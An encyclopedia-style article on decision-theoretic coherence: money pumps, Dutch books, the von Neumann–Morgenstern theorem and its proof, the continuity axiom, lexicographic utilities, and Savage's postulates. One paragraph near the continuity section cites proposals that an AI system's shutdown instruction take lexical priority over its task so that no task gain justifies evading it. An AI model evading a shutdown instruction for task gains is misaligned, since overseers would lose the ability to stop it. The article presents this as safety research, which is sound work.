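# Coherence theorems, Dutch books and money-pump arguments

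## Preferences, credences and three kinds of coherence result

Coherence theorems, Dutch books and money-pump arguments belong to decision theory, the study of how beliefs and desires bear on choice, and to the philosophy of probability. They all concern whether an agent's attitudes fit together, where an agent is anything that deliberates and acts, usually a person. Philosophers, economists and statisticians have used them to defend the claims that rational degrees of belief obey the laws of probability and that a rational agent ranks risky options by expected utility, which is the average of how much the agent values each possible result, weighted by the result's probability. Both claims are about the structure of an agent's attitudes and leave open what the agent should want, so agents with very different goals can satisfy them.

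### Outcomes, lotteries and utilities

An outcome is a description of how things turn out that includes everything the agent cares about. If someone cares how she got her money as well as how much she has, the description must include both. A lottery, or prospect, is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as a 3/4 chance of a holiday in Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of one in Amsterdam. An outcome that is certain to happen counts as a lottery with a single prize.

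The basic relation between options is weak preference, written A ≽ B, which means that the agent ranks A at least as high as B. If A ≽ B but not B ≽ A, the agent strictly prefers A, written A ≻ B. If both hold, she is indifferent, written A ~ B. If neither holds, she has a preferential gap.

A gap can look like indifference, since in both cases the agent favours neither option, but a small improvement to one option can distinguish them. Suppose someone favours neither an apple nor an orange, and we add a penny to the apple. If she was indifferent, she should now prefer the apple with the penny. If she could not compare the two fruits, she may well be unable to compare the orange with the apple and penny either. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, the fullest recent defence of such arguments, treats this insensitivity as the mark of a gap. Decision theorists call the improved apple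 a sweetening of the original, written A+. It is certainly better in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same. A souring, A−, is certainly worse in one such respect.

Most philosophers take preference to be a judgment that explains choice. Some economists instead identify it with the disposition to choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), this view leaves no gaps in an agent's preferences, because an agent who has to choose always chooses something.

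A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, usually a number from 0 to 1. The description of a lottery includes the probabilities, but nobody supplies a probability that it will rain tomorrow, so the agent uses its credence instead.

Utilities are numbers that represent preferences. To compare risky options, the distances between these numbers must be meaningful, not just their order. For example, an even chance between options numbered 2 and 4 has an average of 3, while an even chance between options numbered 0 and 5 has an average of 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the four options in the same order but raises the second average to 5, which is higher than the first.

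Lotteries supply the distances. Suppose that a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and set u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1. Now vary the chance of Cardiff in a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam until she is indifferent between the lottery and Bangkok for certain. If that happens at 3/4, Bangkok gets the lottery's expected utility:

u(Bangkok) = 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4.

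The number then affects other choices. An even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam has expected utility 1/2 × 3/4 = 0.375. A 40% chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, has expected utility 0.4, so an expected-utility maximizer with these tastes prefers it. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. If Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok gets 4 and the two lotteries have expected utilities of 2.5 and 2.6, so their ranking is unchanged.

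Utility need not be proportional to money. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes an agent who assigns utilities of 0, 1 and 4 to nothing, £100 and £1,000. A 20% chance of £1,000 is worth £200 on average, but its expected utility is only 0.8, so by her own utilities she does better to take £100 for certain, which has a utility of 1.

### From axioms to numbers

In the traveller's case, we assumed the averaging rule and derived the utility from it. A representation theorem assumes only conditions on preferences and proves that any agent whose preferences meet them acts as if maximizing some number.

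The simplest example involves no probabilities. Preferences over a finite set of options are complete if, for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. They are transitive if A ≽ C whenever A ≽ B and B ≽ C. Preferences satisfy both conditions if and only if there is a function u such that u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B.

For the proof, let u(X) be the number of options Y in the set for which X ≽ Y, counting X itself. If A ≽ B, then by transitivity every option counted for B is also counted for A, so u(A) ≥ u(B). If A ≻ B, then A is also counted for itself but not for B, so u(A) > u(B). By completeness, either A ≽ B or B ≻ A, so these cases cover every pair. Conversely, no numbers can represent a cycle of strict preferences, which would require u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), or a gap, which would require two numbers neither of which is at least as large as the other. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's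 theorem has the same form, but its options are lotteries and it adds two axioms, independence and continuity. The theorem yields utilities whose averages rank the lotteries.

The proof uses no premise about rationality. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, define a "rational preference ranking" by conditions much like these, and observe that mountains ordered by height, cars ordered by price and the positive integers also satisfy the definition. The theorem implies a norm for people only if we add the premise that a rational person's preferences must satisfy the axioms, and no theorem about orderings can establish that premise. A critic who thinks that a sensible person may be unable to compare two careers can accept the whole proof and reject the premise.

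### From a violation to a sure loss

Exploitation arguments are meant to supply the missing premise. They describe a situation in which someone who violates an axiom makes choices that are certain to leave her worse off.

In Gustafsson's opening example, set in 1955, a university dean has three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate already holds A. She prefers C to A because it pays a lot more. She prefers B to C because the extra prestige outweighs a small cut in salary, and she prefers A to B for the same reason. The dean offers to replace A with C for a bribe of $20, and she pays. For another $20 he replaces C with B, and for a third $20 he replaces B with A. She now has the contract she started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean is offering her C again.

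This is a money pump. A Dutch book similarly exploits incoherent credences, using a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Someone who has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, and bets by those credences, will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it does not. She spends $1.20 and collects $1 whether or not it rains.

Both stories require that the dean know no more than the candidate, since otherwise her loss might show only that she was ignorant. This requirement is standard, and appears in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments*, for instance. The pump also requires that she be willing to pay for what she prefers. An agent who preferred C to A but would not give up a cent for it would be safe. Gustafsson rules this out by assuming that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another also prefers some worsened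 version of the better thing to the other. The payment need not be money, and would have to be something else if the candidate were indifferent to money.

The example shows only that, given these preferences and these offers, the candidate loses $60. Concluding that the preferences are irrational takes further premises, which *Money-Pump Arguments* spells out. One is that it is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free. Another is that if a set of preferences would force the agent into irrationality in some possible situation, then the preferences are irrational in every situation, including those where no dean offers trades. Given the second premise, the argument doesn't depend on predicting actual losses, so replying that nobody will ever offer these trades doesn't answer it. But that premise is a substantial claim, and someone could hold instead that preferences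 are good enough if they work well in every situation the agent will ever meet.

A money pump is forcing if the agent's preferences require her to take every losing step, and non-forcing if they merely permit some of those steps. A non-forcing pump makes it harder to argue that the agent is irrational, because her preferences also allow her to avoid the loss.

### Beaten in every state

Dominance theorems compare an agent's option, or her state of mind, with its rivals across the possible states of the world, without involving an exploiter. An option is dominated if some available rival is better in at least one state and worse in none. The theorems show that if an agent lacks a certain property, her option or state of mind is dominated, often by a rival that is better in every state.

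A set of credences, such as the rain credences used earlier, can be scored by its squared error. This is the sum, over all the propositions, of the squared difference between the credence and the truth (1 if true, 0 if false). Lower scores are better.

| Credences in rain and in no rain | Score if it rains | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 | 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 |
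| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |

The second pair obeys the laws of probability, since its credences add up to 1, and it is closer to the truth in both kinds of weather. No pair of credences beats it in both. The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but a critic can question whether squared error is the right measure of how bad a set of credences is, and whether credences are at fault because another set was certain to score better.

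Those premises differ in kind from the ones a betting argument needs. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, notes that Dutch book arguments and representation theorem arguments both reach their conclusion about belief by connecting beliefs with preferences, which do not clearly belong to the theory of knowledge. The accuracy comparison needs no such connection, but it requires choosing a score.

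Money pumps can also be read as dominance arguments. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* argues that the real point about cyclic preferences is that they lead the agent to a strategy that ends in A− when another strategy open to her would have ended in A, not that she loses money.

### Three ways through a decision tree

Whether the candidate loses $60 depends on how she makes a sequence of choices. Suppose that the dean announces all three offers beforehand, that a refusal ends the bargaining, and that sums this small never reverse her preferences between different contracts. She then faces a decision tree with three choice points and four outcomes. If she refuses the first offer, she keeps A. If she refuses the second, she ends up with C and is $20 poorer. If she refuses the third, she ends up with B and is $40 poorer. If she accepts all three, she ends up with A and is $60 poorer.

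A myopic chooser treats each choice as if it were the last. She starts with A and prefers C to A, B to C, and A to B, even after paying to trade. She therefore accepts all three trades and ends up with A again, but with less money.

A sophisticated chooser predicts her later choices and works back from them, a method called backward induction. At the third point she would accept, since she prefers A less $60 to B less $40. Accepting at the second point would therefore leave her with A less $60, and she prefers C less $20 to that, so she would refuse. Accepting at the first point would then leave her with C less $20, which she prefers to A, the contract she started with. She accepts, pays once and stops. This pump fails against her, so Gustafsson presents others that work even against choosers with foresight.

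A resolute chooser adopts a plan and sticks to it, even when she would have chosen otherwise without the plan. Suppose she resolves to accept two trades and end up with B. At the third offer, she prefers A minus $60 to what she holds, but she sticks to her plan and refuses.

Backward induction relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that what is rational at a choice point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. The resolute candidate violates this principle because she refuses on the basis of a plan she made earlier. Decision theorists have long disputed whether it can be rational to choose this way, mostly in debates about the independence axiom.

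Some authors use "naive" and "myopic" interchangeably, but Gustafsson distinguishes them. Unlike a myopic chooser, a naive chooser looks at the whole tree. She picks a plan with an acceptable ending and starts on it without asking whether she will stick to it. With cyclic preferences, every ending is worse than some other, so she needs a more lenient rule than "pick the best". Under the rule Gustafsson considers, she may set out for B, then abandon the plan at the third offer and pay for A.

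The candidate's preferences stay fixed throughout, unlike those of Ulysses in the best-known example of sophisticated choice. Ulysses wants to hear the sirens and sail home, but he foresees that their song will change what he wants, so he has himself tied to the mast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his problem as a future self with other desires. The candidate cannot blame a change in her desires, which is one reason her losses look like evidence against the preferences themselves.

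### Where the results came from

Daniel Bernoulli ranked gambles by expected utility in 1738, but the coherence results date from the twentieth century. Frank Ramsey, in "Truth and Probability", written in 1926, sketched how to derive both credences and utilities from preferences among gambles. He mentioned only in passing that a cunning bettor could make a book against anyone who broke the laws of probability, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* attributes much of the later confusion about what he meant to that brevity. In 1937 Bruno de Finetti, who identified degrees of belief with betting rates, called them "coherent" when no set of bets at those rates guarantees a loss. Von Neumann and Morgenstern published their axioms for utility in 1944. Davidson and Suppes complained in *A Finitistic Axiomatization of Subjective Probability and Utility* (1956) that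 von Neumann and Morgenstern used numerical probabilities without interpreting them in terms of anything an experimenter could observe. Abraham Wald, whose *Statistical Decision Functions* appeared in 1950, brought dominance into statistics. He showed that, under suitable conditions, the procedures worth considering are those that minimize expected loss for some assignment of probabilities, or limits of such procedures. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) derived probability and utility together from preferences among acts. In 1955 Davidson and colleagues published the first money pump, in which a cynical department head charges a "Mr. S." $25 a trade; they credited the idea to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. Their main complaint against Mr. S. was that his preferences left him with no rational choice, since he would always prefer another job to the one he took.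 Gustafsson traces the phrase "money pump" to a 1965 paper by Edwards, Lindman and Phillips.

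## The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and the continuity axiom

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem derives utilities but takes the probabilities in its lotteries as given. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, von Neumann and Morgenstern understood these probabilities as objective chances. Many later theorists use the agent's credences instead.

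### The four axioms

Write XpY for the lottery that gives X with probability p and Y otherwise, where X and Y may be outcomes or further lotteries. In the form that Gustafsson uses, the axioms apply to all lotteries A, B and C with finitely many possible outcomes:

- Completeness: A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Independence: if A ≻ B, then ApC ≻ BpC for every probability p strictly between 0 and 1.
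- Continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, then there are probabilities p and q strictly between 0 and 1 such that ApC ≻ B ≻ AqC.

Independence means that a preference between two options never reverses or disappears when you add the same chance of a third option to both. Continuity means that a gamble between the best and worst of three options is better than the middle one if the chance of the best is high enough, and worse if that chance is low enough.

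The exact wording of continuity matters. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, formalizes the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, but the continuity axiom there assumes only A ≽ B ≽ C and A ≻ C. When B is A itself, the axiom requires a mixture of A and C that is better than A. Independence rules this out, so only agents who are indifferent among all lotteries satisfy all of Li's axioms.

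With the axioms as Gustafsson words them, the theorem covers far more agents. An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome a real number, such that for all lotteries X and Y

X ≽ Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y),

where EU(X) is the expected utility of X according to u. Any other function that does this has the form au + b, with a greater than zero.

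### The proof

One direction is short. Suppose that an agent ranks lotteries by expected utility. Her preferences are complete and transitive because the ordering of the real numbers is. They satisfy independence because

EU(ApC) − EU(BpC) = p × (EU(A) − EU(B)),

which is positive whenever EU(A) is greater than EU(B). They satisfy continuity because EU(ApC) rises smoothly from EU(C) to EU(A) as p goes from 0 to 1, so it is below EU(B) when p is close enough to 0 and above it when p is close enough to 1.

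For the other direction, suppose that her preferences satisfy the axioms and that there are finitely many outcomes. By completeness and transitivity, some outcome T is at least as good as all the others, and some outcome W is at least as bad as all the others. If she is indifferent between T and W, we can give every outcome a utility of zero. Otherwise T ≻ W, and we measure each outcome's utility by comparing it with lotteries between T and W.

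A higher chance of T, with W otherwise, is always better. For example, a 0.8 chance of T is better than a 0.6 chance. The 0.8 lottery is better than W, since by independence T0.8W ≻ W0.8W, and W0.8W is just W. The 0.6 lottery amounts to a 3/4 chance of playing the 0.8 lottery and a 1/4 chance of W, because 3/4 × 0.8 = 0.6. Since W is worse than the 0.8 lottery, this mixture is also worse than the 0.8 lottery, by independence. The same argument works for any two chances.

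Each outcome matches exactly one chance of T. This is clear for T and W and for anything she likes equally well, so take an outcome X with T ≻ X ≻ W. By continuity, TpW beats X for some chances p and loses to it for others. Since higher chances are better, there is a cutoff c such that the lottery wins at every chance above c and loses at every chance below it. At c itself she must be indifferent:

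- If TcW were better than X, continuity applied to TcW ≻ X ≻ W would let us mix in a little W and still beat X. But the mixture has a chance of T below c, where the lottery loses.
- If TcW were worse than X, continuity applied to T ≻ X ≻ TcW would let us mix in a little T and still lose to X. But the mixture has a chance of T above c, where the lottery wins.

Call this cutoff the utility of X. T then has utility 1 and W has utility 0.

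Now take any lottery, with outcomes X₁, …, Xₙ and probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. Replace each outcome with the lottery between T and W that she likes equally well. Only T and W remain, and the total chance of T is

p₁u(X₁) + … + pₙu(Xₙ),

which is the expected utility of the original lottery. If these replacements leave her indifferent, then every lottery is exactly as good as a chance of T equal to its expected utility. Since she prefers higher chances of T, she ranks lotteries by expected utility.

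The independence axiom covers only strict preference, so it remains to show that the replacements leave her indifferent. Suppose that A ~ B but ApC ≻ BpC, and that some lottery D is better than both A and B. By independence, DqB is better than B, and so better than A, for every q above zero. Applying independence again gives (DqB)pC ≻ ApC for every such q. But DpC ≻ ApC ≻ BpC, so by continuity ApC is better than (DpC)q(BpC) for some q above zero. This is a contradiction, because (DpC)q(BpC) is the same lottery as (DqB)pC. If nothing is better than A and B, a mirror-image argument uses a lottery worse than both. If nothing is worse either, she is indifferent among all lotteries anyway.

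### A worked example, and what the numbers fix

Suppose an agent can win $0, $1 million or $5 million and prefers more money to less. She is indifferent between getting $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 0.9 chance of $5 million and a 0.1 chance of $0. If we set u($0) = 0 and u($5M) = 1, then u($1M) = 0.9.

This one judgment determines how she must rank every lottery over the three prizes. Suppose she can choose between a 0.5 chance of $1 million and a 0.4 chance of $5 million, again with nothing otherwise. Since she is indifferent between $1 million and a 0.9 chance of $5 million, the first lottery is equivalent to a 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 chance of $5 million. She must therefore prefer it, even though its average payout is $500,000 and the other's is $2 million. If her point of indifference had been 0.7, the first lottery would have been equivalent to a 0.35 chance of $5 million, and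 she would have had to prefer the second.

To see why the utilities are unique up to zero point and unit, let v be any other function whose averages rank the lotteries correctly. She is indifferent between X and a u(X) chance of T, with W otherwise, so v must give both the same average:

v(X) = u(X)v(T) + (1 − u(X))v(W) = v(W) + (v(T) − v(W)) × u(X).

Once we choose values for T and W, all the other values are determined. With v($0) = −10 and v($5M) = 50, for instance, v($1M) must be −10 + 60 × 0.9 = 44. The two lotteries then have averages of 17 and 14, in the same order as before. Ratios of differences also stay the same. On both scales, the step from nothing to $1 million is nine times as large as the step from $1 million to $5 million. Ratios of the utilities themselves are not meaningful in this way, because they change with the scale, here from 0.45/0.4 to 17/14.

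This uniqueness holds only among functions whose averages rank the lotteries. Squaring the first set of expected utilities keeps the lotteries in the same order, but a lottery's number is then no longer the average of its prizes' numbers. The theorem therefore shows that an average can describe the agent's preferences, but not that every numerical description of them is an average.

### Compound lotteries and infinite lotteries

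The proof repeatedly treats a lottery over lotteries as identical to the simple lottery with the same final probabilities. This assumption is part of the definition of a mixture rather than one of the listed axioms. In Li's definition, for example, mixing lotteries p and q with weight α produces a lottery that gives each outcome x the probability αp(x) + (1 − α)q(x) and retains no other information about the two stages.

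If a coin toss decides whether someone enters a raffle with a 0.4 chance of winning a holiday, the theory treats this as a single 0.2 chance of the holiday. A person who would pay extra for the two-stage version because she enjoys the suspense has a preference that the theory cannot represent. We could include the suspense in the outcomes, so that a holiday won after two stages differs from one won after a single stage. But then replacing one prize with an equally good lottery would add a stage and so change the other prizes too, and the proof depends on such replacements.

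The restriction to finitely many outcomes is partly a convenience. If there is no best or worst outcome, we can pick any two outcomes A and B, where the agent prefers A to B, and set u(A) = 1 and u(B) = 0. If she prefers X to A, and is indifferent between A for certain and a lottery that gives X with probability p and B otherwise, then u(X) = 1/p. The theorem does need each lottery to have only finitely many possible outcomes, and Gustafsson restricts expected utility theory in the same way.

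Without that restriction, unbounded utilities can give a lottery infinite expected utility. If utilities have no upper limit, there are outcomes X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, each better than the last, with utilities of at least 2, 4, 8 and so on. Let S be the lottery that gives these outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each outcome adds at least 1 to the expected utility of S, which is therefore infinite.

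Besides lacking a finite expected utility, S also conflicts with continuity. Let Sₙ be a version of S that pays X₁ in place of every outcome after the nth, so that Sₙ is a finite lottery with an expected utility of at least n. S never pays less than Sₙ, so an agent who respects dominance finds S at least as good as Sₙ for every n. S is therefore better than every finite lottery. By the same reasoning, so is any lottery that gives a positive chance of S and X₁ otherwise. But S ≻ X₂ ≻ X₁, so continuity requires that such a lottery be worse than X₂ when the chance of S is small enough. An agent who respects dominance and satisfies the axioms for lotteries like S must therefore have bounded utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022) lists infinite or unbounded value among the four major challenges to expected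 utility theory.

### Life without continuity

An agent can violate continuity with only three outcomes. In Gustafsson's example, which goes back to the economist Armen Alchian, someone prefers two candy bars to one and prefers either to sudden death, but will not accept any chance of death for the second bar. If a lottery gives her either two bars or death, she prefers one bar for certain whenever death is possible, and prefers the lottery only when two bars are certain. No probability makes her indifferent, so one bar has no utility on the scale between death and two bars.

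Few people behave this way, since anyone who crosses a road to buy a candy bar accepts some risk of death for it. But these preferences satisfy the other three axioms. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) restates a 1954 theorem by the mathematician Melvin Hausner about preferences that satisfy those three axioms but not necessarily continuity. The restatement uses a two-way form of independence: A ≽ B if and only if ApC ≽ BpC. An agent's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and this form of independence exactly when we can give each outcome a list of numbers, average the lists entry by entry for each lottery, and compare lotteries lexicographically, meaning by the first entry where their averaged lists differ.

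For the candy lover, two entries are enough:

| Option | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden death | −1 | 0 |
| One candy bar | 0 | 1 |
| Two candy bars | 0 | 2 |
| Two bars, with a one-in-a-million chance of death | −0.000001 | 1.999998 |

The last option is worse than one candy bar on the first entry, so its larger second entry makes no difference. If two options carry the same risk of death, she chooses the one with more expected candy. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that this two-entry form follows whenever continuity holds among the safe lotteries and there is a single outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe one.

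Preferences determine the lists less precisely than they determine ordinary utilities. We can rescale and shift each entry, and also add any multiple of an earlier entry to a later one, without changing any choice. For example, adding −100 times the first entry to the second changes death from (−1, 0) to (−1, 100).

An ordinary expected-utility maximizer can come very close to these preferences. If one bar has a utility of 1, two bars 2 and death minus one billion, the agent accepts a risk of death for the second bar only when that risk is below about one in a billion. For any finite set of lotteries, an agent with a large enough penalty for death ranks them exactly as the lexicographic agent does. So a finite number of choices that fit the other three axioms can't prove that someone violates continuity.

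The two agents still differ in principle. Lexicographic preferences are also awkward in practice, because almost any two actions differ at least slightly in their chance of death. An agent who took the first entry literally would therefore almost never consider the second. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that lexicographic goals suit only cases where the agent cannot trade one goal for another, and that such cases may be uncommon.

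They are interested in artificial agents that should put safety before everything else. They show that, under standard conditions, an agent with such preferences that makes a series of decisions can still follow a fixed rule that is best from every starting point. An agent that instead maximizes reward subject to a cap on expected harm may have no such rule, and this approach violates independence as well as continuity. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, similarly propose that an instruction to shut down should have lexical priority over an AI system's task, so that no gain on the task could justify evading the instruction.

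### Infinitesimal utilities

The real numbers have the Archimedean property, which means that for any two positive numbers, enough copies of the smaller add up to more than the larger. Utilities are non-Archimedean if one difference in utility is so much larger than another that no number of copies of the smaller can match it.

Non-Archimedean utilities can still be single numbers. Let ε be an infinitesimal, a positive quantity smaller than every positive real number, and write the pair (x, y) as x + yε. Death then has a utility of −1, one candy bar ε and two bars 2ε. A lottery with a real chance p of death, and two bars otherwise, has an expected utility of

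−p + 2(1 − p)ε,

which is less than ε however small p is. The candy lover turns out to maximize expected utility after all, but in a larger number system.

In *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025), Pedersen and Alexander report that von Neumann and Morgenstern briefly considered lexicographic utility in the 1947 edition of their book. Pedersen and Alexander prove a much more general result about gambles whose payoffs in utility depend on the state of the world. They call preferences among gambles coherent, roughly, if no finite combination of exchanges that the agent accepts adds up to a loss. They prove that a complete and transitive ranking of a suitably rich set of gambles is coherent exactly when it orders them by their expectation in some ordered number system that extends the reals. The numbers can be power series in an infinitesimal,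 such as 3 + 2ε − 5ε², and the first term in which two series differ determines which is larger. Unlike Hausner's lists, these numbers can be multiplied and divided, so they can serve as probabilities as well as utilities.

Infinitesimal probabilities also solve a problem that doesn't involve infinitely bad outcomes. Suppose a dart will land on exactly one of uncountably many points. For each point there is a free ticket that pays $1 if the dart lands there and nothing otherwise. Taking a ticket is never worse than refusing it and is better in one case, so an agent who avoids dominated options should prefer every ticket to nothing. She cannot do this with real-valued probabilities, because for every positive integer n, at most n points can have a probability of 1/n or more. All but countably many points therefore have probability zero, and tickets on those points have an expected value of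 zero.

De Finetti's notion of coherence permits her indifference because it rules out only losses of at least some fixed amount in every state. Pedersen and Alexander also define a stricter notion that rules out her indifference, and an agent can satisfy it by giving each point an infinitesimal probability. So when there are infinitely many states, someone who defends real-valued expected utility by appeal to dominance has to explain why violating dominance is acceptable here.

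### Two pumps that almost work

Gustafsson argues that continuity is nonetheless a requirement of rationality. Suppose that an agent satisfies the other three axioms and has the preferences A ≻ B ≻ C. If some mixture of A and C were as good as B, then by independence a mixture with a slightly higher chance of A would be better than B, and one with a slightly lower chance would be worse, as continuity requires. So an agent who violates continuity must either prefer B to every mixture of A and C, as the candy lover does, or prefer every such mixture to B.

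The Lexi-Pessimist Pump targets agents like the candy lover. She holds a lottery that gives two bars with probability q and death otherwise. An exploiter offers to replace it with two bars for certain, for a fee of 10 cents. As with the dean's trades, we can assume that so small a fee does not reverse her preference for two bars over one. She also prefers one bar to any lottery that carries a risk of death, so by transitivity she pays the fee, however small the lottery's chance of death.

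The Lexi-Optimist Pump applies to agents who prefer every mixture to B. Suppose someone with $60 prefers any chance of eternal bliss, with nothing otherwise, to $100. Since she prefers $100 to $60, she also prefers any chance of bliss to $60, and she will pay all $60 for a ticket with probability q of bliss, however small q is. The exploiter collects $60 and almost certainly never has to deliver anything.

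Neither agent suffers a sure loss. Paying 10 cents saves the pessimist's life in some cases, and the optimist's ticket might win. Gustafsson therefore calls this argument only "almost a money-pump argument". It requires a new premise, the Principle of Limit Unexploitability, according to which it is irrational to pay a fixed amount when one could have walked away for free and is arbitrarily likely to end up with what one already had, minus the payment. Gustafsson concedes that this may be less plausible than the corresponding principle for sure losses, but still finds it compelling.

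No money pump for continuity can do without the new premise. Gustafsson points to a rule called Stochastic Leximin, which roughly prefers the lottery with the smaller chance of the worst outcome, breaking ties by the next worst, and so on. It satisfies the other three axioms and violates continuity, but no exploiter can extract a sure loss from someone who follows it. The same holds for any agent with Hausner's lexicographic utilities who foresees her later choices in a finite decision tree. Because her preferences satisfy independence, the plan she ranks best at the start is still best when she reaches each later choice. She therefore carries out a plan at least as good as any other, which cannot leave her certain to end up with a worse version of something she could have kept.

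The agents can also reply that if bliss is infinitely better than money, a tiny chance of it is worth $60, so nobody has cheated the optimist. Gustafsson answers that she should then be willing to pay any finite amount for any increase in the chance of bliss, however small, "which seems fanatic". But in a note he allows that infinite differences in value might justify such behaviour, and concludes that the argument seems compelling for agents who have no rationally permitted infinite differences in their preferences. This concession leaves the argument with little force against agents who violate continuity. Given the other axioms, violating continuity means treating some differences in value as infinitely larger than others, so someone who thinks rationality permits this has no independent reason to accept the Principle of Limit Unexploitability.

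Some agents who satisfy continuity can also be charged with fanaticism. An expected-utility maximizer won't pay $60 for a chance at a fixed prize if the chance is small enough. But if her utilities are unbounded, then for any chance, however small, she would pay $60 if the prize were good enough. Someone who objects to paying large sums for minute chances therefore needs bounded utilities as well as continuity.

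## Deriving probability and utility together: Savage and Jeffrey–Bolker

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes probabilities as given, but a mountaineer considering a summit attempt has to judge for herself how likely a storm is. Even if she has good weather statistics, she has to decide whether they apply to that day. Theorems for such cases start from an agent's preferences among options whose results depend on facts she is unsure of, and derive both her credences and her utilities.

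### Ramsey's method

Ramsey sketched the basic idea in 1926, and Gaifman and Liu (2018) reconstruct it step by step in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*. We first need a proposition whose truth the agent does not care about in itself, which Ramsey called ethically neutral. Suppose "this coin will land heads" is one. Our traveller prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam, but doesn't mind whether she gets Cardiff on heads and Amsterdam on tails or the other way round. Her credence in heads is then 1/2.

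The coin can now measure utilities, with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1 as before. If she is indifferent between Dublin for certain and a toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam, then Dublin is halfway up the scale, at 1/2. If she is indifferent between Bangkok and a toss between Cardiff and Dublin, then Bangkok is at 3/4. Finally, the utilities measure her other credences. Suppose that rain makes no difference to how much she values any of these trips, and that she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a ticket to Cardiff if it rains tomorrow and to Amsterdam if it does not. Her credence in rain is

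(3/4 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 3/4.

This works only if every suitable set of three outcomes gives the same number for rain. Ramsey made that an axiom. Gaifman and Liu object that, by elementary algebra, the axiom is a disguised assumption that the agent already averages her values using some number for each proposition. Savage's theory doesn't assume this at the start.

### Savage's omelette

Savage separated outcomes, which the agent cares about, from states, which describe the facts she is unsure of and cannot control. An event is a set of states. An act is a function that assigns one outcome to each state.

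In Savage's example, someone has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and John has to finish the omelette. A sixth egg may be rotten.

| Act | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five good eggs wasted |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelette |
| Break it into a saucer first | Six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, saucer to wash |

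Suppose John's utilities are 1 and 0 in the first row, 0.7 and 0.8 in the second, and 0.95 and 0.75 in the third. If his credence that the egg is good is 0.9, the three acts have expected utilities of 0.9, 0.71 and 0.93, so he should use the saucer. But he should also use it at any credence between 1/6 and 15/16, so we can learn little about his credence from his choice, even if we already know his utilities.

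Savage solved this by considering many more acts. He assumed that the agent has preferences among all functions from states to outcomes. With two states and six outcomes, there are 36 such acts, although John can perform only three of them.

### The seven postulates

Savage imposed seven postulates on these preferences. In plain words:

- P1: The agent's preferences among acts are complete and transitive.
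- P2: If two acts have the same outcomes in some states, her preference between them does not depend on what those shared outcomes are.
- P3: If she prefers one outcome to another, she also prefers getting it on any event that she does not rule out, when everything else stays the same.
- P4: Which of two events she would rather bet on does not depend on the prize.
- P5: She is not indifferent among all outcomes.
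- P6: If she prefers f to g, then for any outcome x we can divide the states into finitely many events, each so improbable that giving either act the outcome x on one of them would not change her preference.
- P7: If, given some event, she finds f at least as good as every outcome that g might have, then she finds f at least as good as g given that event.

P7 matters only for acts with infinitely many possible outcomes. P2 is the postulate that most writers call the sure-thing principle. Its exact content concerns four acts of this form:

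| Act | If E occurs | If E does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| f | X | Z |
| g | Y | Z |
| f′ | X | W |
| g′ | Y | W |

The principle requires that f ≽ g exactly when f′ ≽ g′, which lets us define preference given an event. An agent finds f at least as good as g given E if she would find f at least as good after we changed the acts outside E so that they agree there. By P2, it doesn't matter how we make them agree.

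Savage introduced the sure-thing principle with a businessman who is considering buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would win, so he decides to buy without knowing. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, point out that Savage meant the principle as an informal idea behind P2, P3 and P7, and prove that P2 is equivalent to one precise version of it.

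P2 supports the businessman in two steps. Suppose a mixed act is to buy if the Democrat wins and not buy if the Republican wins. It differs from not buying only if the Democrat wins, so by P2 it is at least as good as not buying. Buying regardless of who wins differs from the mixed act only if the Republican wins, so by P2 it is at least as good as the mixed act and, by transitivity, at least as good as not buying.

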